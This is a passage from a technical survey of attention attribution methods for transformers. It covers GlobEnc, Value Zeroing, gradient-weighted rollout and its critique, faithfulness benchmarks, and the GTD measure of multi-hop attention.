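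In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) kept vector lengths but extended the decomposition to the second residual connection and normalisation, after the feed-forward block. They then rolled out the resulting matrices and compared the scores with gradients multiplied by the input, a common measure of how sensitive an answer is to each token. The table shows the average rank correlation for BERT on a sentiment task.

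| Edges used in rollout | Correlation with gradient scores |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual share of one half | −0.24 |
| Attention weights, measured residual shares | 0.19 |
| Vector lengths, residual share of one half | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual vectors | 0.73 |
| Also the first normalisation | −0.21 |
| Also both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

Replacing the fixed share with measured shares helped, whether the edges used attention weights or vector lengths. Including only the first normalisation undid the gains, so covering more of the layer doesn't always give a better estimate. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, so the problem may lie in combining normalisation with vector lengths. The comparison is not exact, because Ferrando and colleagues tested their estimates by deleting tokens, while Modarressi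 and colleagues measured agreement with gradients, which only approximate influence.

GlobEnc does not decompose the feed-forward block. The block is non-linear, so its output isn't a sum of separate outputs for each token. The block affects GlobEnc's scores only through the standard deviation in the second normalisation.

### Removing a value and rerunning the layer

To include the feed-forward block, one can change the layer's input and run the layer again. Mohebbi and others did this with Value Zeroing, which they describe in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). They set token j's value vector to zero in every head of one layer, leave all queries and keys unchanged, and compute the layer's output again. If x̃_i is the normal output at position i and x̃_i^¬j is the output without token j's value, the score is

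C_ij = cosine distance between x̃_i^¬j and x̃_i

Keeping the attention weights fixed isolates what the token contributes through its value vector. Deleting its whole hidden state would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the weights. But with fixed weights, the score doesn't capture the token's influence on where other positions attend. Cosine distance also doesn't measure changes in vector length.

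Setting a token's own value to zero leaves its residual connection in place, so the diagonal entry C_ii measures only what the token contributes to itself through attention. Rolling out these matrices therefore requires accounting for the residual connection separately.

Each test sentence in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* contains one word that determines which answer is grammatical. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time. Value Zeroing gave these words a larger share of the total score than the other layer-by-layer measures did, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. The test assumes that a model relies on this word when it answers correctly, which is likely because no other word in the sentence determines the answer.

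Value Zeroing scores each layer separately. For a whole-model comparison, the researchers used rollout to combine the scores across layers, which reintroduces the assumption that influence multiplies along paths.

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) avoids multiplication by looking for a smaller graph instead of a score for every token. The method starts at the prediction and uses ALTI's measure of closeness to estimate how much each incoming edge contributes. It keeps the edges above a threshold and repeats the process from the nodes those edges come from. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks have their own edges, and the method needs only one run of the model. Ferrando and Voita applied it to Llama 2, a decoder. The resulting graph shows which components were active along the strongest routes, but the threshold, like rollout's discard ratio, can remove weak edges whose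 contributions add up.

| Method | What its edges cover | Multiplies across layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Vector lengths (2020) | Attention and value vectors | No |
| Vector lengths (2021) | The same, plus the first residual connection and normalisation | No |
| Effective attention | Attention and value vectors | No |
| ALTI | Attention, value vectors, first residual connection and normalisation | Yes |
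| GlobEnc | The same as ALTI, plus the second residual connection and normalisation | Yes |
| Value Zeroing | The whole layer | Only for whole-model scores |
| Information flow routes | Heads, residual connections and feed-forward blocks | No |

### Weighting attention by gradients

ALTI stops at the last hidden state, so, as its creators point out, it gives the same map for every class. Gradients bring in the chosen answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), simplified their earlier method by dropping the relevance scores that it traced back through every part of the network. For each layer they compute

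Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

where ∇A is the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight, ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. A matrix R starts as the identity, and each layer, from the bottom up, updates it by

R ← R + ĀR

This is the same as multiplying R by I + Ā, so the method is still a form of rollout, but the rows of R no longer sum to 1.

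Suppose the classification token attends to a dog patch with a weight of 0.6 and to a cat patch with a weight of 0.3. If the gradients for the class "dog" are 2 and −1, the products are 1.2 and −0.3. Negative products are set to zero, so the dog patch gets 1.2 and the cat patch gets zero. For the class "cat", the attention weights are the same, but the gradients might be −1 and 3. The products are then −0.6 and 0.9, so the dog patch gets zero and the cat patch gets 0.9.

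The gradient also accounts for the value vectors, which raw attention weights ignore. A head's output is AV, so the gradient with respect to A_ij is the dot product of token j's value vector with the gradient at the head's output for position i. A token with a tiny value vector therefore gets a small edge weight, however much attention it receives. The gradient also accounts for later feed-forward blocks and normalisations, but only through a linear approximation around the current input. As in the gradient-based versions of attention flow, the contributions of opposing heads don't cancel.

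### The September 2026 critique

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, argue that the repeated multiplication makes no sense once gradients are involved. For three layers, the product expands to

(I + Ā_3)(I + Ā_2)(I + Ā_1) = I + (Ā_3 + Ā_2 + Ā_1) + (Ā_3Ā_2 + Ā_3Ā_1 + Ā_2Ā_1) + Ā_3Ā_2Ā_1

An ordinary attention weight has no units, but an entry of Ā has the units of the model's output. If the model predicts a length in metres, each entry is in metres, a product of two entries is in square metres and a product of three is in cubic metres, yet the method adds them all together.

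Cui and Fan's toy model has a classification token and two patches, with three layers of single-head attention and residual connections but no feed-forward blocks, normalisation or value matrices. Its output is the sum of the numbers in the classification token's final vector. With small inputs, the single terms give patch scores of 0.0472 and 0.0496, and the products add only about 0.001 to each. When the inputs are 10,000 times larger, the single terms grow to about 470 and 500, but the products grow to 4.8 million and 8.6 million, so they determine the result.

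The toy model is linear, so these scores can be compared with exact contributions. Each row below gives the two patches' shares of their combined score, calculated from the model's numbers.

| Calculation | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution to the output, at either scale | 46% | 54% |
| Gradient-weighted rollout, small inputs | 49% | 51% |
| Gradient-weighted rollout, large inputs | 36% | 64% |
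| Ordinary rollout | 53% | 47% |

Scaling the inputs scales the output by the same factor and doesn't change each patch's true share, so the shift from 49% to 36% is entirely an error of the method. Scaling doesn't affect ordinary rollout, but ordinary rollout ranks the patches in the wrong order because it ignores the size of their vectors.

To see which case real models resemble, Cui and Fan measured Ā in the image model ViT-Base on 5,000 photographs. The average entry was 0.0000212, so with 197 tokens an average row sums to about 0.004. If every row in all 12 layers had that sum, paths with two or more attention hops would carry about 2% of the weight that passes through attention, compared with more than 99% in standard rollout of the same depth. The 2% figure is rough because row sums vary. But when Cui and Fan removed patches in order of importance, the full method and the plain sum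 of single terms gave nearly identical results.

For this model, then, gradient-weighted rollout measures little more than direct attention from the classification token, summed over layers. Rollout was meant to account for the mixing of patches at positions in upper layers, but this version attributes position j in every layer to patch j.

The critique's algebra holds for any transformer, and so does the dependence on the scale of the output. The dramatic version of the toy example is less realistic, because layer normalisation stops a real model's hidden states from growing in proportion to its inputs. The choice between a class's probability and its raw score before softmax is more likely to cause trouble, because the two can differ greatly in scale.

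The evidence that products are negligible is strongest for ViT-Base. Cui and Fan also report tiny average values for LXMERT, which combines images and text, and DETR, which detects objects. However, 1,025 of DETR's 26.5 billion entries were 1 or more, which could matter in particular images. Chefer and colleagues had already noticed that gradients make the accumulated self-attention values small, so in layers where one kind of input attends to another, they rescale each row of those values to sum to 1 before multiplying. Paths with extra hops can then count as much as direct ones even when Ā is small. Cui and Fan did not test decoder language models, and their paper is a preprint.

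They propose instead summing each position's integrated gradients over all layers. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input, which captures curvature that a single gradient misses. But this method again attributes whatever a position holds in an upper layer to the patch that started there. They judge the method by how close the sum of each layer's scores is to the model's output, and a small error doesn't show that the scores belong to the right patches.

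### What better edges cannot repair

Every method that sums over paths assigns each token an amount of influence and assumes that these amounts add up to the total. A feed-forward block can break this assumption within a single layer. Let a be 1 if the word "not" has reached a position and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for "good". A unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 when only one is, so neither word has an effect on its own.

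A different unit might output 1 when either word is present, like the model in the Shapley example. If both words are present, a fair division gives each word one half for either unit, so the edges are the same whether a unit needs both words or only one. Removing one word at a time, as Value Zeroing does, distinguishes the units, but the two words' effects no longer add up to the output of 1. They add up to 2 for the first unit and 0 for the second.

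Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of dividing a prediction among its inputs relies on assumptions, including assumptions about what it means for an input to be absent. Multiplying edges across layers of an attention graph also assumes that the upper layer responds in proportion to a change in the lower one. This assumption would remain even if every edge recorded exactly what happens when one value is removed from one layer. A unit that stays at zero until its input reaches a threshold doesn't respond proportionally, and neither does softmax, which can move attention to a different token after a small change in a query.

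## Testing whether the scores find the tokens that matter

Researchers test path-based scores by changing the input and measuring how the output responds, because no choice of edge weights guarantees that a score is right. They call a score faithful if it reflects what changes the model's output. Rollout's results range from very good to no better than chance, depending on the model, the data and the test.

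### How the tests work

The simplest test ranks the tokens by score and again by how much blanking each one changes the probability of the answer. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d_i is the difference between token i's two ranks and n is the number of tokens. ρ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With five tokens, swapping either the top two or the bottom two lowers ρ from 1 to 0.90, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the method found the most important token. Blanking one token at a time also misses words that can substitute for each other, like the two words in the Shapley example.

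Some researchers compare the scores with gradients instead, which takes one backward pass rather than one run per token. Gradients describe the effect of only very small changes in the input, so a low correlation may be due to this limitation rather than to a problem with the scores.

To draw a deletion curve, a researcher removes the highest-scoring parts of the input first and plots the model's probability for its answer as more parts are removed. The area under the curve (AUC) is small if the method ranked the important parts first. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring parts first, so a larger area is better. An AUC means little by itself, because it also depends on how confident the model was at the start and how easily it fails when any part of the input is removed. It should be compared with the AUC for a random order or for removal from the lowest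 score upwards. A random ranking gives the same result on average in both directions, so a gap between the two is evidence that the ranking is informative.

Text benchmarks often use the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) and a measure called log-odds:

AOPC(k) = average of [p(x) − p(x_k)],  log-odds(k) = average of log[p(x_k) / p(x)]

In both measures, p is the probability of the model's original answer, x is the text, and x_k is the text after masking the k% of tokens with the highest scores. A text whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.45 contributes 0.45 to AOPC and −0.69 to log-odds. If the probability falls to 0.009, the contributions are 0.89 and −4.6, so a few extreme drops can dominate log-odds. Despite its name, the log-odds measure uses probabilities, not odds.

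All these tests create unusual inputs, such as a sentence with half its words masked. The model may then fail because the input is strange, not because it lost the evidence it needed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark that addressed this problem by retraining models on the altered images. Several methods did little better than random rankings in that benchmark. However, a retrained model may rely on different evidence from the model the scores were supposed to explain.

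Two methods can also do equally well on a deletion test while giving different explanations. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared three gradient-based methods on models that plan delivery routes. Removing the top-scored item changed the decision at rates within 0.02 of each other for all three methods, but they differed on which kind of information mattered most.

Tests of overlap compare a heat map with a region that people have marked, such as the outline of an object. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area the two share by the total area they cover. A high IoU means the map matches what people expect, but if a model recognises boats by the water around them, even a perfectly faithful map would have a low IoU.

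Randomisation checks replace the model's learned weights with random ones. An explanation that stays the same afterwards can't depend on anything the model learned. Rollout may fail this check in decoders, because the causal mask pushes its scores towards the first token even when the weights are random. Scores that pass the check depend on training but may still be wrong.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

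Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Most of their tests used a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top.

Attention and gradients agreed only weakly. Their average rank correlation, measured with Kendall's τ, was about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Kendall's τ is based on how many pairs of words the two rankings put in the same order. Gradients agreed considerably better than attention did with the effects of removing words.

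Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead but left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed this prediction by a median of 0.006. They concluded that a heat map highlighting "waste" can't show why the model reached its answer, since a map highlighting "was" would fit the answer equally well.

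Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the conclusion from the altered weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, so it would not have produced the weights inserted from outside. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text, which made them easier to find. And another possible explanation doesn't make the original one wrong, unless an explanation has to be unique.

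Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On hospital records, equal weights lowered the score for identifying diabetes from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention mattered more there.

*Attention is not not Explanation* made the search for alternative attention weights fairer by training a whole second model to match the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. The second model matched them, but its weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. The paper then gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On film-review sentences, this network reached an F1 score of 0.824 with the original weights,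 0.812 with equal weights and 0.592 with the alternative ones, so the original weights contained useful information that the alternatives lacked. On a task about anaemia, though, the alternatives did just as well (0.932 against 0.931).

Later results suggest that how freely attention can be changed depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that alternative weights generally reduced accuracy in matching the original predictions more when the model had also learned to fill in masked words.

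Both arguments apply to rollout and flow. Every attention matrix might have been different without changing the answer, so a rollout map isn't necessarily unique either. But changing one layer's attention weights also changes the hidden states that later layers use to compute theirs, so inserting arbitrary matrices is even less realistic than with one attention layer. A fair test would train a second transformer to make the same predictions with different rollout scores. Different attention patterns in the upper layers alone would not be enough, because those layers barely affect rollout in a deep model.

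Jain and Wallace also tested simple encoders that keep each word's vector separate until the attention layer. With these encoders, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film-review sentences was 0.69 instead of about 0.4. This result gives more support to the idea behind rollout, because attention weights seem to track importance better before the mixing that rollout and flow try to correct for.

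### The original experiment

Abnar and Zuidema tested this correction on their six-layer encoder for predicting verb number. For 2,000 test sentences, they compared each method's scores for the answer token with the effect of blanking out each input token. The table gives the average Spearman correlation at each layer.

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
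| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the top layer, rollout and flow were far better than raw attention. But raw attention in layer 1 scored 0.69, so in this model one could have read the first layer and skipped the path calculations. That fits Jain and Wallace's result, since layer 1 attends to vectors that no attention layer has mixed yet. The correlations with gradients were 0.53 for raw attention in layer 1, 0.54 for rollout in layer 6 and 0.61 for flow in layer 6, so only flow was clearly better than raw attention in layer 1. Rollout and flow do offer a fixed rule, which is useful because a user of a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

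Rollout's low score in layer 1 is odd because it differs from raw attention there only by the residual adjustment, which moves the answer token to the top of the ranking and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. If the raw scores use the same average over heads, the whole drop from 0.69 to 0.32 comes from moving that one token. By layer 6, the path that stays at the answer token in every layer carries only 1.6% of the weight, so part of rollout's improvement with depth may come from the answer token moving back down the ranking.

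Rollout and flow also helped explain one of the model's mistakes. In a sentence beginning "here the NNS differ in that the female", where NNS stands for a plural noun, the missing verb should be singular, but the model predicted a plural one. Both methods gave NNS a high score. Replacing it with a singular noun changed the prediction to singular, which confirmed that NNS had caused the mistake.

The results were much weaker for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained here to classify the sentiment of film reviews. At the top layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema used only 100 sentences and did not report a blanking test for this model, so the low correlations could partly be due to the gradients being a poor measure of importance. Overall agreement with a gradient-based method was similarly weak in Biccari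 and colleagues' models for tabular data.

### Text classifiers

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared 14 methods on pretrained encoders for five text datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDb), Yelp and Amazon reviews, and news articles. They masked 10% to 90% of the tokens in steps of 10 points. Each cell below gives two average AOPC values. The left value is for masking the highest-scoring tokens first, where higher is better, and the right value is for masking the lowest-scoring tokens first, where lower is better.

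| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 / 0.184 | 0.329 / 0.151 | 0.383 / 0.157 | 0.353 / 0.129 | 0.301 / 0.101 |
| Rollout | 0.322 / 0.221 | 0.354 / 0.123 | 0.260 / 0.169 | 0.304 / 0.171 | 0.249 / 0.117 |
| Plain flow (AF) | 0.371 / 0.199 | 0.313 / 0.061 | 0.398 / 0.153 | 0.388 / – | 0.352 / 0.106 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 / 0.150 | 0.350 / 0.026 | 0.409 / 0.130 | 0.434 / 0.134 | 0.393 / 0.052 |
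| Gradient-weighted flow (AGF) | 0.427 / 0.084 | 0.498 / 0.014 | 0.429 / 0.121 | 0.439 / 0.092 | 0.398 / 0.037 |

The value for flow on Amazon is missing because the published figure is probably a copying error. It is identical to the figure for masking the highest-scoring tokens.

When masking started with the highest-scoring tokens, rollout came last of the 14 methods on every dataset except IMDb. It still ranked tokens better than chance, because its left number is larger than its right one on every dataset. The gap was 0.09 to 0.23 for rollout, 0.16 to 0.23 for raw attention and 0.25 to 0.34 for integrated gradients.

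Flow came last on IMDb by the left number, but it identified unimportant tokens well there, and its gap of 0.25 was larger than rollout's or raw attention's. The benchmark uses Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's joint version of flow, which has no residual edges, so the comparison with rollout doesn't isolate the effect of taking minimums instead of products.

Which of two methods scores better can also depend on the metric. On SST-2, a plain gradient method beat rollout on AOPC (0.354 against 0.322), but rollout had the better log-odds (−0.887 against −0.313).

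These results don't directly contradict those of Abnar and Zuidema, who trained a small model on a task where one noun usually determines the answer. The later benchmark used pretrained models on tasks where many words contribute, and masked many tokens at once. It is closer to the DistilBERT experiment and to Modarressi and colleagues' experiment, where standard rollout did poorly in BERT.

For decoders, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) kept the original attention weights fixed while weakening parts of the input. Even with those weights fixed, several methods, including three based on gradients, consistently did better than raw attention, so some words the model attended to had little effect on its output.

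### Image classifiers

Rollout's best result comes from *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, which trained four kinds of model to recognise nine defect patterns on maps of silicon wafers. Rollout on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, had the lowest deletion AUC, at 0.211. The other three models used Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's feature maps by gradients, and their AUCs ranged from 0.432 to 0.525.

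That comparison changes both the model and the method, so the tests on ViT-Tiny alone are more informative. The table also includes results for a pretrained ViT-Tiny that the researchers fine-tuned on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products with and without defects. RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records how the prediction changes.

| Deletion AUC on ViT-Tiny (lower is better) | Wafer maps | MVTec AD |
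|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | – |
| Random order | 0.480 | – |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Rollout | 0.221 | 0.770 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |

The 0.221 for rollout comes from one training run, and the 0.211 above comes from three. Combining the layers improved on last-layer attention for both datasets, but RISE beat both methods. On MVTec AD, rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst deletion AUC of the four model-method pairs. It also had the highest overlap with the marked defects, with an IoU of 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other models. The rollout maps covered the defects but did not give high ranks to the pixels that ViT-Tiny relied on.

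The wafer result also depended on how the researchers removed pixels. They normally set the pixels to zero, which means background on a wafer map. When they blurred the pixels instead, rollout's AUC rose from 0.221 to 0.693, while Grad-CAM on one of the other models scored 0.559. Blurring can leave traces of a compact defect, so zero is probably the better choice for wafer maps, but the same isn't true of ordinary photographs.

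Poolpol and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a study of 116 breast MRI scans. They compared seven methods on a vision transformer that classified scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions with an accuracy of 0.57. When they replaced patches with black, a random order had a deletion AUC of 0.355 and the gradient-based methods ranged from 0.346 to 0.358, so the test hardly distinguished these methods from chance. They preferred attention masking, which stops the transformer from attending to the removed patches instead of replacing them. With masking, the random order scored 0.512 and Grad-CAM 0.336.

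They also argued that comparing rollout with methods that use the chosen class is unfair, so they made versions of the gradient methods that average over all three classes.

| Method | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout, averaged over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |
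| Gradient-weighted rollout, chosen class | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM, chosen class | 0.336 | 0.637 |

Rollout was clearly better than chance but no better than last-layer attention, so multiplying the attention matrices across layers did not help here. Much of the gradient methods' advantage came from using class information. Without it, Grad-CAM did worse than rollout.

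Two other image benchmarks were less favourable to rollout. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) measured the gap between removing the least and the most important patches first. On ImageNet, the gap was 0.27 for rollout and 0.34 to 0.38 for three methods that depend on the class. On a two-class version of the PASCAL VOC dataset, it was 0.15 for rollout and 0.40 to 0.46 for the others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measured how well the scores on a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16, matched the effects of altering the image. Rollout's two correlations were −0.023 and −0.120. Its maps were very stable when the input changed slightly, but they were also nearly flat, and a flat map is stable whatever the model does.

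### Models that combine images and text

In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) tested methods on models that give text answers about images. They replaced up to 90% of the pixels with an average colour and measured the perplexity of the correct answer relative to its value for the intact image. The table gives the area under the curve of relative perplexity against the share of pixels replaced, for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The left number, for replacing the highest-scoring pixels first, should be high, and the right number, for replacing the lowest-scoring pixels first, should be low.

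| Model | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 11.47 / 4.36 | 6.13 / 3.12 | 12.60 / 3.74 |
| PaliGemma | 1.71 / 1.45 | 1.68 / 1.49 | 1.74 / 1.32 |
| Florence-2 | 0.78 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.81 |

Rollout did much worse than raw attention at finding the important pixels for BakLLaVA, and slightly worse for PaliGemma. It looks best on Florence-2, but that result means little because every method scored below 0.9, the area expected if removing pixels had no effect. Scores below 0.9 mean that, on average, the correct answer became more likely as pixels were removed.

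Rollout's overlap with marked objects (IoU) also differed by architecture. It was about 20% on the decoders LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA, within one point of raw attention. On Florence-2, which has a separate encoder, it was 26.6%, compared with 21.2% for raw attention. The causal mask's bias towards early tokens may explain the difference, but Bousselham and colleagues did not test this.

Their own method, DEX-AR, did best in most of these tests, and Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's AGF did best in most of theirs, but people who introduce a method usually choose the tests. The industrial and breast MRI studies are more independent evidence because neither was meant to promote a new method.

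Across the benchmarks, rollout did best in small models trained from scratch for one narrow task, such as predicting verb number or classifying wafer maps. It did less well in DistilBERT, the pretrained text classifiers and the pretrained ViT-Tiny. The industrial researchers suggest that attention may be less closely aligned with the final decision when a model is pretrained on something else. The sample is too small to confirm this, and the tasks also differed.

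### When to choose rollout or flow

Rollout is reasonable for a quick look at a vision transformer with a classification token, particularly when the software gives access to attention weights but can't run a backward pass. It's best to first compare its token ranking with a random one on the model and data being studied. The wafer maps are the clearest case of rollout beating a gradient method on the same model.

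Speed is a weaker argument for rollout. Bousselham and colleagues measured 0.51 seconds per image for rollout on BakLLaVA, 0.65 for attention multiplied by gradients and 11.8 for RISE. Rollout therefore saves a lot of time compared with RISE, which uses thousands of random deletions, but little compared with a simple gradient method.

The evidence on flow comes from text encoders. In the 2025 benchmark, flow beat rollout on four of the five datasets. It also beat LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions on many altered copies of the text, on four. Integrated gradients beat flow on all five, so flow is mainly worth considering when gradients are unavailable.

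Gradient methods are better for explaining why a model chose one class over another, and the results for decoders also favour them. When the decision is important, directly measuring the effect of removing parts of the input is safer. Blanking each word of a 20-word sentence in turn takes only 20 extra runs, and rollout and flow only approximated the results of blanking even in Abnar and Zuidema's most favourable experiment.

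## Measuring multi-hop attention inside a single head

Rollout and attention flow trace paths across layers. Multiplying a single head's attention matrix by itself traces paths within that head. Global Token Dependency (GTD) uses these products to give each head one number, and TokenRank uses them to rank the tokens within a head.

### What the square of an attention matrix means

A row-stochastic matrix defines a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. For an attention matrix A, the states are tokens, and a walk at token i moves to token j with probability A_ij. The square of the matrix has the entries

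(A²)_ij = Σ_k A_ik A_kj

which give the probability that a walk from i is at j after two steps. Likewise, A^t describes t steps. The rows of every power still sum to 1.

The layer-1 matrix in the three-token example included a residual connection. Without it, the rows of attention weights are [0.8, 0.2, 0], [0.6, 0.2, 0.2] and [0.2, 0.2, 0.6]. The table shows where a walk from token 3 ends.

| Steps | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
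|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Token 3 attends only weakly to token 1, but tokens 1 and 2 both attend mostly to token 1, so within a few hops most of token 3's attention weight is on token 1.

A head acts only once each time the model runs. Suppose the answer token has a weight of 0.70 on "cabinets" and "cabinets" has a weight of 0.60 on "key". A², the square of the head's attention matrix, then includes a path from the answer token to "key" with a weight of 0.42. But the head computes both rows at the same time from the same incoming hidden states. The answer token therefore receives the state of "cabinets" from before the head added anything from "key", and no information about "key" travels along this path. If the same two weights came from successive layers, with "cabinets" attending to "key"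 in the earlier one, the product would describe a route that information could take.

A head applies its attention matrix A only once, and the next layer computes new weights from new hidden states. This is true even of ALBERT, which uses the same learned parameters in every layer. A² therefore describes how the weights in one matrix are arranged and doesn't correspond to any step the model performs. In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) concede that attention implements only direct influence between tokens. They argue that indirect paths are still useful for understanding a head, a claim experiments can test.

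### The definitions of GTD and indirect entropy

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Localization in Small Scale*, introduced GTD to study small models whose heads tend to focus on very few tokens. They begin by adding up the paths of two or more hops:

G = Σ_{t=2}^{K} β^{t−1} A^t

Here K is the length of the longest path, and β is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives longer paths less weight. With their settings of β = 0.9 and K = 4, this is

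G = 0.9A² + 0.81A³ + 0.729A⁴

GTD compares the size of this matrix with the size of the original:

GTD = ‖G‖² / (‖A‖² + ‖G‖²)

The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix, ‖·‖², is the sum of its squared entries. For the three-token example, ‖A‖² is 1.56 and ‖G‖² is 8.72, so GTD is 8.72/(1.56 + 8.72), or 0.85. The formula does not include a residual edge.

The exponent t in the published formula almost certainly means a matrix power, although it is attached to a single entry of A and could be read as raising each weight to the power t. Lee and colleagues describe G as a sum over paths of length t and compare it to adding up the powers of a graph's adjacency matrix. Raising each weight to a power would not account for the intermediate tokens on those paths.

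They also define indirect entropy, which measures how widely the indirect weights spread. If G̃ is G with each row rescaled to sum to 1, and n is the number of tokens, then

H_ind = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_j G̃_ij log G̃_ij

Indirect entropy is 0 if every row of G puts all its weight on one token, and log m if every row spreads its weight evenly over m tokens. Using natural logarithms, it is 0.87 for the three-token example, out of a maximum of 1.10.

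Lee and colleagues describe GTD as the relative attention mass from paths of two or more hops. They interpret very low values as a sign that attention has collapsed onto a few tokens, and very high values as a possible sign of noisy or overly diffuse attention.

### Why GTD is not a share of attention mass

Indirect paths supply 71% of the combined attention mass in every row of every head, whatever the attention weights are. Each row of A, A², A³ and A⁴ sums to 1, so each row of G sums to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439, and the indirect share is 2.439/(1 + 2.439). Lee and colleagues do not make this calculation or the ones below that follow from it, but all of these use only the paper's definitions.

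GTD varies between heads only because it squares the entries before adding them. A single weight of 1 has a square of 1, whereas four weights of 0.25 have squares that add up to just 0.25. Let C(A) be the sum of squared weights in a row of A, averaged over the rows, and let C(G̃) be the same quantity for the rescaled matrix G̃. Both measure concentration. They equal 1 when every row puts all its weight on one token and 1/n when every row spreads its weight evenly over all n tokens. Since 2.439² is about 5.95,

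GTD = 5.95 C(G̃) / (C(A) + 5.95 C(G̃))

With these settings, GTD depends only on how concentrated the indirect weights are compared with the direct ones. If they are equally concentrated, GTD is 5.95/6.95, or 0.856. GTD averaged 0.75 in an unmodified BERT-Mini, the smallest model that Lee and colleagues trained. In a head with that value, the indirect weights are about half as concentrated as the direct ones.

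### Which attention patterns score high

The table gives both measures for some simple patterns. For patterns that use previous tokens, the values assume a text long enough that the first few tokens hardly affect the total.

| Where each token attends | GTD | Indirect entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Only to itself | 0.856 | 0 |
| Only to one token, the same for all | 0.856 | 0 |
| Evenly to all 100 tokens | 0.856 | 4.61 |
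| Half to the first token, half to the previous token | 0.897 | 0.57 |
| Evenly to the two previous tokens | 0.687 | 1.77 |
| Only to the previous token | 0.666 | 1.09 |
| Evenly to two scattered tokens | 0.389 | 3.13 |

The patterns that score 0.856 all satisfy A² = A, meaning that a second step changes nothing. Every higher power then also equals A, so G = 2.439A and ‖G‖² = 5.95‖A‖². Any head whose rows are all identical satisfies A² = A, whether the shared row is uniform or concentrated on one token.

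If each token attends only to the previous one, walks of two, three and four steps end at three different tokens. Each row of G contains the separate entries 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, whose squares add up to 2.00 instead of 5.95. GTD is 2.00/3.00, or 0.666. A cyclic shift, in which the first token also attends to the last, gives the same value for any text of three or more tokens.

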